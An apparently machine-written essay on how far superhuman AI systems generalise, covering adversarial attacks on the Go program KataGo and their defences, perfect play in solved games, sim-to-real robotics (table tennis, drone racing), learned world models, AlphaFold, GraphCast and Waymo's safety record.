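Hanabi depends on coordination. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints to play their cards in the right order. Regular partners often agree on extra meanings for hints, such as "play this card now". In the two-player game, Ataraxos averaged 24.65 points out of 25, a record for a program. But all the players in these tests were versions of Ataraxos. Like the two cars that learned to keep left, they may have settled on a code that a newcomer wouldn't know, so the record doesn't show how well Ataraxos would play with people.

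The board game Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players each command a European power and reveal their moves simultaneously. A player usually needs allies to win, but nothing forces allies to keep their promises. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program purely by self-play on a version without negotiation. It reached superhuman play in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, the same approach produced a strategy incompatible with those of programs that had learned from human games. The simulator was exact and the score reliable in both cases, so the difference must come from something the two conditions leave out.

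The researchers solved this by using human games. A later program for Diplomacy without negotiation learned by self-play, with a penalty for departing from a policy that imitated people. In a tournament with 62 people, it had a higher average score than everyone who played more than two games. Ataraxos has a similar penalty, but one that pulls it towards random play instead of human habits.

Meta's Cicero, announced in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation by text message. It combined planning with a language model trained on messages from human games. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. This was strong but not superhuman. Self-play alone couldn't have taught Cicero to negotiate with people, because training copies of a program only with each other doesn't reward them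 for using English.

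## Whether superhuman players can still be beaten

A program can be far stronger than any human in normal play and still lose nearly every game to an opponent trained against it. This has happened even in Go, a two-player game with no hidden information, where programs have outplayed the best humans for about a decade. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, even though the opponent plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

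### Training an attacker

KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, but Wang and colleagues trained their attacker on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker's search used KataGo's network, rather than its own, to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights, so anyone with a copy of the program could do the same.

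An untrained attacker would lose every game to KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against an early, weak version that didn't search, and moved to a stronger version each time the attacker won often enough. Towards the end, they kept increasing KataGo's search, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

The researchers' first attacker found a loophole in the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo, playing without search, would pass when it seemed far ahead. But under the computer rules it had trained on, a few stray enemy stones were enough to cancel the points for a large area. The attacker won 99.9% of these games after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while that could still change the result, and the attacker lost all its next 1,000 games. A second attacker, trained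 against the patched program, found a weakness that has been much harder to fix.

### The ring

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The second attacker builds a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside. In this simplified position, X is KataGo, O is the attacker and dots are empty points:

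```
. O O O O O O O .
O X X X X X X X O
O X O O O O . X O
O X X X X X X X O
. O O O O O O O .
```

The only empty point next to the ring is the gap inside it. O can capture all 16 X stones by playing there, unless X plays there first, which captures the four O stones inside and makes the ring safe. Tseng, McLean and colleagues note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that amateurs can almost always defend against the trap by capturing the inner group early.

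KataGo often doesn't make that capture. In real games the ring is larger and the last chance to save it comes several moves before the end, so a short search can miss that chance. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often collapsed only one move before it lost the ring.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman with more than 128 simulations a move. With 4,096, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million simulations a move, which would take a fast home computer over an hour per move.

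These results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which is how far it falls short of perfect play against its worst opponent. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and the players take each colour equally often, perfect play guarantees an average of 0. KataGo with 4,096 simulations won 2.7% of its games and lost 97.3%, an average of about −0.95, so its exploitability is at least about 0.95. A program that lost every game would have an exploitability of 1, so KataGo is almost as bad as the worst possible player by this measure, even though it is one of the best Go players in the world.

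Training the attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, the program it beat, which was still not a trivial amount. Tseng and colleagues later revised that figure to 10%. The attacker played about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

### A human learns the trick

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then set the same trap without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the Go server KGS, a version of KataGo that another developer ran. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Pelrine beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, even when they ran 100,000 simulations a move.

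Other people have since used the ring to beat several more of the top programs. So more than one network has the weakness, and humans can exploit it too.

Self-play should remove such a weakness, but only if one of the copies finds it. The moves that set the trap look terrible unless the opponent then fails to defend, so nothing in self-play encourages a copy of KataGo to keep trying them. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged the positions in the passing trick because they were very unlike those in its self-play games. The attacker's own network accurately predicted the results of the games in which it used the trick, so a network can learn to judge such positions.

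### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to protect a Go program. The first was to start some of its self-play games from ring positions. KataGo's developers had begun doing this in December 2022, at first in 0.08% of games and later in a few tenths of a percent. This defense stopped the original attacker completely. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new networks, it learned to build rings of a different shape.

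They also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final version nearly always beat every attacker it had trained against, as long as it could search a little. It still lost often to the attacker trained in one further round, and to a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It had also become worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the KataGo network it started from.

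The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule breaks down on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This program was also vulnerable to the ring attack, although they estimate that it played at the level of the top humans when it had 32,768 simulations a move.

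| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, one further round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
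| Nine-round arms race | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because the transformer had trained only briefly and the attacker used more than four times as much computing. But the original attacker, which had never played the transformer before, also won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 simulations. This suggests that the convolutional design isn't the cause of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause.

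The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of its games against the arms-race version at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. Blocking any one known attack also took little computing. In the arms race, finding attacks to train on took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a program that trained on enough different attacks might become fully robust, but nine rounds of the arms race weren't enough.

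It isn't clear whether KataGo still has the weakness as of late 2026. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and its developers had already trained it on examples of both the newer rings and the two-stone gift. A retrained attacker still beat it. Tseng and colleagues also mention another group's hybrid of the two network designs, which resisted ring positions better but not completely.

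### Shin Jin-seo's two wins

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. He had a two-stone head start and five hours in each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

According to the Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a two-stone handicap is worth about 17 points. Shin Jin-seo lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. In the second, he chose a long standard opening that settled much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. Even so, he said he thought he was losing at one stage.

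Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, a Korean given a two-stone head start, won the third game by 11.5 points, avoiding big fights and holding on to his territory. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) called him the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had done so years earlier without a head start.

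The handicap gives a rough measure of how far ahead KataGo is. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says that humans can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms, and that the conditions were meant to give both sides about an equal chance. If the chances were equal, KataGo at 20 seconds a move is roughly two stones stronger than the best human player.

Guancha put Shin's chance of winning at 99% at the start of the third game. Such figures normally come from a program and assume that both sides will play as well as the program does. The same two-stone head start had rarely been enough for human professionals. The Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, which Guancha cites, said that KataGo had won its earlier two-stone games against them by overwhelming margins.

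Three games are too few to measure the gap in playing strength precisely. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would still win at least two out of three about 22% of the time. Most observers had thought that even one win would be a good result for Shin.

Shin needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo playing normally, while Pelrine could beat a version of KataGo with the ring attack even after giving it a nine-stone head start. A fair handicap therefore depends greatly on whether the human plays normally or exploits the program's weakness.

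### Superhuman play and perfect play

KataGo also makes mistakes, so perfect play must be further from human play than KataGo is. Professionals used to guess how large the gap between human and perfect play was. In *Code Name*, a 2026 forum thread about handicap games, one player recalled a remark he attributed to Go Seigen, one of the great players of the twentieth century. Go Seigen supposedly said that he would have an uncertain game against God with two stones and would be quite sure of winning with three. If Shin needs two stones against KataGo at 20 seconds a move, Go Seigen's estimate was probably optimistic. Nobody can check, because Go is too large to compute perfect play.

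Checkers is small enough that Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta were able to prove, in 2007, that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their program Chinook had been playing at world-championship level since the 1990s, but the guarantee that no opponent could ever beat it came more than a decade later. The guarantee covers only games from the usual starting position. Perfect play in the strict sense requires a best move for every position that could be set up on a checkers board, and the proof doesn't provide that.

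Schaeffer's team worked backwards from positions with few pieces, whose results a computer can calculate exactly, and searched forwards from the start of the game until the two searches met. AlphaZero's training does not prove that it plays perfectly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tested how close it comes to perfect play in two games where an exact solver can check every move.

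One was Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid of six rows and seven columns and try to line up four. The other was Chomp, in which players take turns choosing a square of a rectangular chocolate bar and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses.

The solver for Chomp gives each position *s* a Grundy number,

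*g*(*s*) = the smallest of 0, 1, 2, ... that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away

and the player to move is losing exactly when *g* is 0. The poisoned square alone has *g* = 0. A strip of two squares can only become the poisoned square alone, so its number is 1. Now take an L of three squares, with the poison at the corner. Either safe move leaves a strip of two, with number 1, so the L has *g* = 0 and the player to move loses. A player facing a 2 × 2 bar should therefore take the square diagonally opposite the poison and leave the L. Perfect play means leaving a position with *g* = 0 whenever one is available.

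In Chomp, the first player can win on any square bar by taking the square diagonally next to the poison, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying on one arm whatever the opponent does on the other. In its recorded games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 bars, Kong and colleagues' AlphaZero-style agent moved correctly on every turn when it could force a win. Other rectangular bars generally have no such simple strategy, though the first player can still always force a win. On these bars, the agent's first move gave up the forced win in all 120 games.

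Kong and colleagues also trained a second version of the agent, which got the solver's best moves as an extra lesson during training.

| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Best moves in full games | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 79% | 59% |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 85% | 77% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 61% | 50% |
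| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 95% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 47% | 40% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 83% |

Both games are far smaller than Go, and both have an exact simulator and a reliable score. The agents came from a small university project, so more training might remove many of the errors. There were also only 34 to 56 random positions per game. The extra lesson can't help with Go or chess, because it requires a solver that already has the correct answers.

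The agent in the last row played 60 full games without a mistake but chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. It had learned to play perfectly in positions that came up in its own games, but was less reliable elsewhere.

### How much the weaknesses matter

No human can match the best Go programs in normal play, but until at least 2024 an expert who knew the right trick could still beat the strongest public program.

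One reading is that such weaknesses are real but rare, and make little practical difference. After KataGo came out in 2019, many professionals and enthusiasts used it to practise and analyse games, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. They needed about a million games to find the ring. A Go student who wants to know the best move in an ordinary position loses nothing because KataGo misjudges rings. Similarly, a system that plans delivery routes has to handle traffic and weather, but no opponent is searching for the one map on which it fails. For tasks like these, the buyer cares about average performance, and the two-condition view mostly holds.

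The other reading is that self-play teaches a system about the positions that strong players reach and leaves it unreliable everywhere else. This is harmless until somebody can gain by steering the system into unfamiliar positions. Wang and colleagues give the example of automated financial trading, where a rival who found a weakness like the ring could exploit it repeatedly. Fraud detection and computer security face a similar risk. KataGo had an exact simulator and a reliable score and was still beaten, so these don't help much here.

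The evidence supports the second reading as an explanation of why the weaknesses exist, and the first as a guide to most uses. For forecasting, it makes sense to ask whether anyone benefits when the system fails at a given task. If someone does, a record of beating the best humans is weak evidence of how the system will perform, because humans playing normally don't search for failures as an attacker does. Even Pim Niemeijer, who had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the Stratego program Ataraxos, couldn't play a million practice games.

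Other training methods may do better. Wang and colleagues suggest borrowing the equilibrium methods used in poker and Stratego, or training a program against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. Owners can also keep updating their systems. KataGo was frozen during the attacks, and a program that learned from each defeat would be harder to beat. This is a reasonable defence when only a game of Go is at stake, but a poor one when the first defeat could empty a trading account.

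## Whether an accurate simulator is necessary

KataGo and Ataraxos practised in simulators that reproduced their games exactly. Nobody can write down exact rules for a table tennis ball, a protein or a busy junction, so a method that needed such rules would never get far beyond games. Without exact rules, some developers use an approximate simulator, some train a network to act as the simulator, and some skip practice and learn from records of what happened.

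### Why small errors add up

A robot trained in a simulator learns what to do in the situations the simulator produces. A gust of wind, a worn motor or unexpected lighting can put the real robot in a situation it has never practised. Suppose the chance of this is 1% at each step, independently of the other steps. The robot then has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without meeting such a situation. At 0.1% per step, it has a 90% chance. Errors also tend to compound, because a robot in an unfamiliar situation is more likely to act badly, and each bad action takes it further from anything it practised. These problems account for a large part of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a robot's performance in simulation and in the real world.

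Engineers can improve the physics, but they can also stop the policy from relying on the details. In domain randomisation, the trainer picks new values for the uncertain quantities before each practice run, such as the strength of the motors and the drag of the air. Training then looks for the policy *π* with the highest

average over *ξ* of score(*π*, *ξ*)

where *ξ* is one set of those values. A policy that works only when the motors have exactly their nominal strength will have a low average. The hope is that the real robot will behave like one more random draw.

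A policy that has to cope with both weak and strong motors must leave more room for error than one trained for a known motor strength. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) warns that too much randomisation leads to low success rates and poor transfer to new places, while too little produces a policy that works on only one track.

### Ace, the table tennis robot

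Table tennis is a hard test for an approximate simulator because small errors in modeling the ball quickly lead to missed shots. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes Ace, a robot arm on rails that Sony AI built for the sport. Ace learned its rally shots entirely in simulation.

The simulator used equations for gravity, air drag, the curve that spin gives the ball, and the bounce off the table and the racket. A small neural network, trained on real shots, corrected the racket equations. In each practice episode, one ball came towards the robot, and the policy chose a new movement every 32 milliseconds until the robot hit or missed the ball. To imitate real sensors, the simulator gave the policy late and noisy measurements and left some out. During training, a second network, the critic, evaluated the policy's actions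 and received the true position and spin of the ball. The critic could use perfect information that is unavailable in the real world because the robot doesn't need the critic in a match.

Splitting the game into single shots also limits how far errors can build up. Players often have less than half a second between shots, so Ace makes about 15 decisions per shot. If each decision had a 1% chance of taking it out of familiar situations, it would stay within them for the whole of 86% of shots. The next shot would then start from fresh measurements.

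The training score depended on whether Ace missed the ball, hit it without returning it, or returned it, with extra terms for placement and spin. Dürr and colleagues explain that they didn't score winning the point because that would have required a model of how human opponents move and reply, which they didn't have. This proxy seems to have shaped Ace's style. The human players won points with shots that were harder than their average, while Ace won mostly by returning the ball.

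Ace also reacts much faster than its opponents. Nine cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second, with an average error of 3 millimetres, and three more camera systems follow the logo printed on the ball to measure its spin. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) puts the total delay between seeing and acting at 20.2 milliseconds, against about 230 for elite players. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 40 centimetres during Ace's delay and 4.6 metres during an elite player's, which is well over the length of the table. Some of Ace's success therefore comes from its cameras and motors, and a robot with human reaction times might need a much better policy to play as well.

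In April 2025, Ace won three of its five matches against elite players, who had trained intensively for more than ten years. It lost both matches against professionals, winning one of seven games. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that an improved version beat seven of the eight professionals it played between February and April 2026. The professionals included Miu Hirano, once ranked fifth in the world, and Miyuu Kihara, then ranked 26th.

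Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without external umpires. Ace lost at least one match to three of the four men it played but to only one of the four women, which fits Hirano's estimate that it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Sony AI says that every opponent was new to Ace, so the matches are weak evidence of how well it would do against someone who had studied it. One of the women, Shiomi, played a second session three weeks after her first and lost every match, though the robot may have improved in the meantime.

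Ace improved partly because the team corrected the simulator. When Ace faced stronger opponents, who hit harder, the team found that the simulator overestimated drag at high speed, so smashes that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality. Under the published drag equation, a ball travelling at 20 metres a second slows down at about 62 metres per second squared, over six times the acceleration of gravity. Overstating drag by 10% would put the simulated ball about 5 centimetres short, more than its own width, by the time the real ball had crossed the table.

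The team refitted all the physics models to data from the matches and added the professionals' shots to the training set. They also gave Ace larger networks, stronger motors and faster ball detection, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the simulator. At the start, though, the simulator only had to be good enough to produce a robot that could compete with strong players, because those games supplied the data to improve the simulator. Improving a simulator this way works in table tennis because losing a point does no harm.

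### Racing drones

Drone racing suits approximate simulators at least as well, since a drone flies the same known course repeatedly and is scored on its time. In 2022, the drone Swift became the first to beat champion human pilots. Its successors have performed well when they had exact position data, but less reliably when they had to estimate their position from a camera.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes a drone that won a knockout tournament against three human world champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The drone located itself with a single camera and motion sensors, without outside help. The network that flew it had three layers of 64 neurons and learned in a simulator. For most versions of the network, the simulator varied most physical quantities by 40% or more.

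The drone's best official time for the two-lap course was 16.59 seconds, while two human pilots who raced each other for third place took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds. But none of the three champions recorded a finishing time against the drone, and the drone didn't record one in the final either.

Bahnam and colleagues trained several versions, and the faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable took about 23 seconds and completed 38 of its 43 flights. For every version, simulated times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted real crashes poorly. The simulator modeled the physics roughly correctly but left out the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. A simulator can therefore be accurate about how fast a system will be and still be wrong about how often it will fail, and outside a race the failure rate usually matters more.

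The next year, in January 2026, a human, Minchan Kim, beat the Technology Innovation Institute's drone by five heats to four, according to *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), which was written for the institute. The drone was often faster, but it crashed more and, unlike Kim, couldn't recover from a mistake in flight. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the drone's team, said that unfamiliar lighting could confuse the camera and that disturbed air from another drone could upset the sensors. The team had trained with disturbances, but, she said, "you only discover the problems after the flight."

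At the same event, four autonomous drones raced each other. Two hit gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course, and one finished.

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones for this situation. Their simulator included the air that each drone pushes down onto the others, and the drones learned by racing each other. Without further training in the real world, the drones then raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, who flew an identical aircraft. In five one-on-one races, the drone always finished, while Schaepper completed an average of 53% of the course before crashing. He had completed every lap when he flew alone, so racing seems to have led him to take risks. In four more races, he faced three drones at once and finished ahead of any of them only once, when two had collided.

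This result comes from only nine races against one pilot. The drones also got their positions from motion-capture cameras around the track, so they avoided the problem that caused crashes for MonoRace and the TII drone. The result is good evidence that an approximate model of flight can be enough for superhuman racing, but much weaker evidence that the same drones could race without those cameras.

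Geles and colleagues also found a real case like that of the two cars that learned to keep left. Four drones that had trained together avoided each other almost perfectly because each kept to its own line. When the researchers raced each drone against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the course. Drones that had trained against varied opponents, including old versions of themselves, completed about 90% with four in the air, but only 56% with eight. Their extra caution slowed them by only 0.03 seconds a lap compared with drones that had learned to fly alone.

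In drone racing, the training reward can be for winning, which wasn't possible for Ace. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) describes drones trained in simulation with a reward for winning but none for flying fast. They still learned to fly fast and use racing tactics, and could then race real drones without more training. This works because the opponent in training is another simulated drone, whereas a simulated table tennis opponent would need a human's arms, legs and habits.

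Car racing allows a rough comparison between a simulated sport and the real one. Sony AI's program GT Sophy reached superhuman control in the video game Gran Turismo in 2022. Four years later, full-size driverless race cars were still a few seconds slower than human drivers around a circuit (Maher 2026, *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit*). Different teams built the two systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator. But Dürr and colleagues point out that a real car has to work out its situation from noisy sensors, which GT Sophy never had to do.

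### Simulators that a network learns

Developers can train a network to simulate the task instead of writing a simulator themselves. DeepMind's MuZero, which followed AlphaZero in 2019, looks ahead without being given the rules. Its first part turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state, along with any reward. The third, like AlphaZero's network, gives a probability for each move and a value for the position.

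MuZero plans with nearly the same search as AlphaZero, except that it steps through predicted hidden states instead of real board positions. In training, it takes a short stretch of a game it has already played and feeds the moves one by one into the part of the model that predicts the next hidden state. After each move, it compares the predicted reward with the actual reward, the predicted value with the later results, and the predicted move probabilities with what the search recommended at the time. It then adjusts the whole model to reduce the differences. The hidden state has to lead to good predictions but doesn't have to resemble the board, so MuZero can ignore the scenery in a video game and track whatever affects the score.

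MuZero used a learned model instead of the game's rules to look ahead. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a record across 57 Atari video games. But it still played its training games in exact simulators, which worked out what each move did and who had won. A system therefore still needs somewhere to practise, even if it isn't given the rules.

A learned model can reduce the amount of practice a system needs, which matters a lot for robots. EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of MuZero, exceeded average human scores on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. A robot could do two hours of real practice, though most physical tasks are harder to learn than an Atari game.

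Planning with a learned model also has its own weakness, because the search picks the plan the model rates highest and so tends to pick plans the model overrates. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-rated plan will look about 3.2 points better than it is. Comparing more plans makes this overestimate larger. The search in Ataraxos had a similar problem until the researchers added a penalty.

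Robotics researchers have started to use these methods on real machines. *SkyDreamer* (2025) applies model-based reinforcement learning, the family to which MuZero belongs, to racing drones that fly by camera. Driving companies train larger versions, called world models, which generate what a car's sensors would record if the car took a given action. In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It can generate scenes the cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado.

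A world model helps to test a self-driving car on rare dangers without waiting for them to happen. But the fewer examples of a danger there are in the model's training data, the less reason there is to trust its simulations of that danger. If a simulated lorry skids in a way that looks realistic but isn't, the car will learn to avoid lorries that move differently from real ones. World models can therefore supplement road data but not replace it.

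### Learning from records

Hassabis says plenty of data can substitute for a simulator, and his main example is AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and a typical chain could fold into about 10^300 shapes. Finding the actual shape by experiment can take years. By the time DeepMind built AlphaFold, biologists had collected about 170,000 structures in a public database.

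AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures. It received a protein's sequence, together with the sequences of related proteins, and predicted where each atom would be. A program compared the prediction with the measured structure and adjusted the network to reduce the error. AlphaFold never folded a simulated protein or tried out actions.

Biologists needed predictions with an average error below one ångström, about the width of an atom. One common way to calculate such an error is to lay the two structures over each other as closely as possible and take

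√((1/*N*) Σ *d*ᵢ²)

where *dᵢ* is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atom *i*, and *N* is the number of atoms. If three atoms are off by 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 ångströms, the error is 0.96. Squaring makes the one bad atom count for most of it.

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached this accuracy in CASP, a biennial competition to predict protein structures that the organisers know but haven't published. DeepMind later used the system to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and by the end of 2024 over two million researchers had used the results.

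Records were enough here because AlphaFold only predicts. Its predictions don't change the protein's shape, so old measurements can score any new prediction. Records are less useful to a system that has to choose actions because, like the hiring firm's records, they rarely show how the rejected options would have turned out.

AlphaFold's accuracy also depends on the data available for a given kind of protein. It does worse on proteins with few known relatives, because it compares relatives to infer which parts of the chain are likely to touch. Some proteins have no single stable shape that a database entry could have recorded for training.

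Weather forecasting is an even more striking case, because systems that learn from records have overtaken excellent simulators on many measures. DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, learned from 39 years of weather data. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours from now, then uses that prediction to make the next one. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes under a minute on one chip. GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures. The centre has run its own AI system alongside its physics-based one since February 2025.

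These systems still depend partly on simulators. GraphCast learned from records that the centre had put together using a physics simulator to fill the gaps left by weather stations and satellites.

A clear error measure can also favour a bad forecast. GraphCast's training penalised the square of the error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit one of two towns, with winds of 100 kilometres an hour in the one it hits and none in the other. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 50 kilometres an hour in both towns, which is certain to be wrong and understates the danger to the town that is hit. Newer systems deal with this by producing many separate forecasts, some with the storm in one town and some in the other.

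Errors on rare events are harder to fix because the records contain few such events. Researchers at the University of Chicago and elsewhere removed all tropical storms of Category 3 and above from a weather model's training data. The trained model underestimated Category 5 storms, the strongest kind. A physics-based model can forecast a storm stronger than any on record because the same equations apply to it, while a system trained only on weaker storms has to extrapolate.

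### Driverless cars

Driving combines all of these methods. Companies record real journeys, replay and alter them in simulators, and now add scenes generated by world models. These methods don't give them an exact model of other road users. Driving was also the forecasters' example of a task whose score is hard to get right, and it has by far the most evidence from daily use of any physical task.

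Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company publishes how their crashes compare with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of its cities. The counts below are calculated from its figures and include crashes that were someone else's fault.

| Crashes over 271 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
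|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury, two vehicles at a junction | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle behind another | 88 | 169 | −48% |

The company has an interest in these numbers, but independent research also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes, according to Carrier Management (2026). The crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

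One reason to discount these figures somewhat is that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no passenger. But this bias can't explain the whole difference, because an empty car is just as dangerous to a pedestrian as a full one, and injuries to pedestrians fell by even more than injuries overall.

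Neither comparison includes freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Deaths are also too rare to compare well. American drivers average somewhat over one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate even 271 million miles would result in only about three. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance.

The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on those roads. That doesn't make them superhuman in the sense that AlphaZero was, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Neither Waymo nor IIHS compared the cars with sober, careful professionals, who would be harder to outperform.

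The cars don't yet do the whole job alone either. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, shows from state regulator data that remote staff helped a car about once every 200 miles, or four times per 100 rides. Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months and resumed at the end of July. Even so, it completed about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, and the month's total was 50% higher than a year earlier.

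### From part of a class to all of it

Proponents of the two-condition view expected a general solver for part of robot manipulation to handle the rest soon afterwards. Driving is a different class of physical tasks, but it shows what happens after a machine masters part of such a class. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and reached its 14th city almost six years later, in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates of its fleet add up to more than 3,600 cars, a third of them in the San Francisco area (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

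That is slow compared with AlphaZero's move from chess to Go. Some of the delay comes from buying cars and getting permission, which have nothing to do with AI. Waymo could expand across much of California only after the state's regulator approved it in August 2026. The pace is also picking up, and three new cities opened at once in September. But Waymo had to do separate work on freeways even though its cars already drove well in the cities next to them. A general solver for driving would not have needed that work.

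Manipulation has further to go. Table tennis is a form of manipulation with just one racket and one ball of standard size and weight, yet Sony AI, which started on Ace in 2020, had to build a special arm, special cameras and a physics model of the ball. Dürr and colleagues suggest that similar techniques could work in factories. They may be right, but the simulator would not carry over, because a factory robot may have to handle cables, cloth and bags of screws, which bend, slip and tangle in ways that are much harder to calculate than a bounce.

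Robots have learned a wider range of manual tasks, and Geles and colleagues cite learned policies that let mobile robots tidy up and cook. Commercial systems still tend to do only part of a job. In May 2025, Amazon said that Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch, could handle about three quarters of the kinds of items its warehouses stock and would request a person's help with the rest. Humanoid robots also get help that a human worker wouldn't. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, the table tennis robots detected the ball only through ten cameras mounted around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

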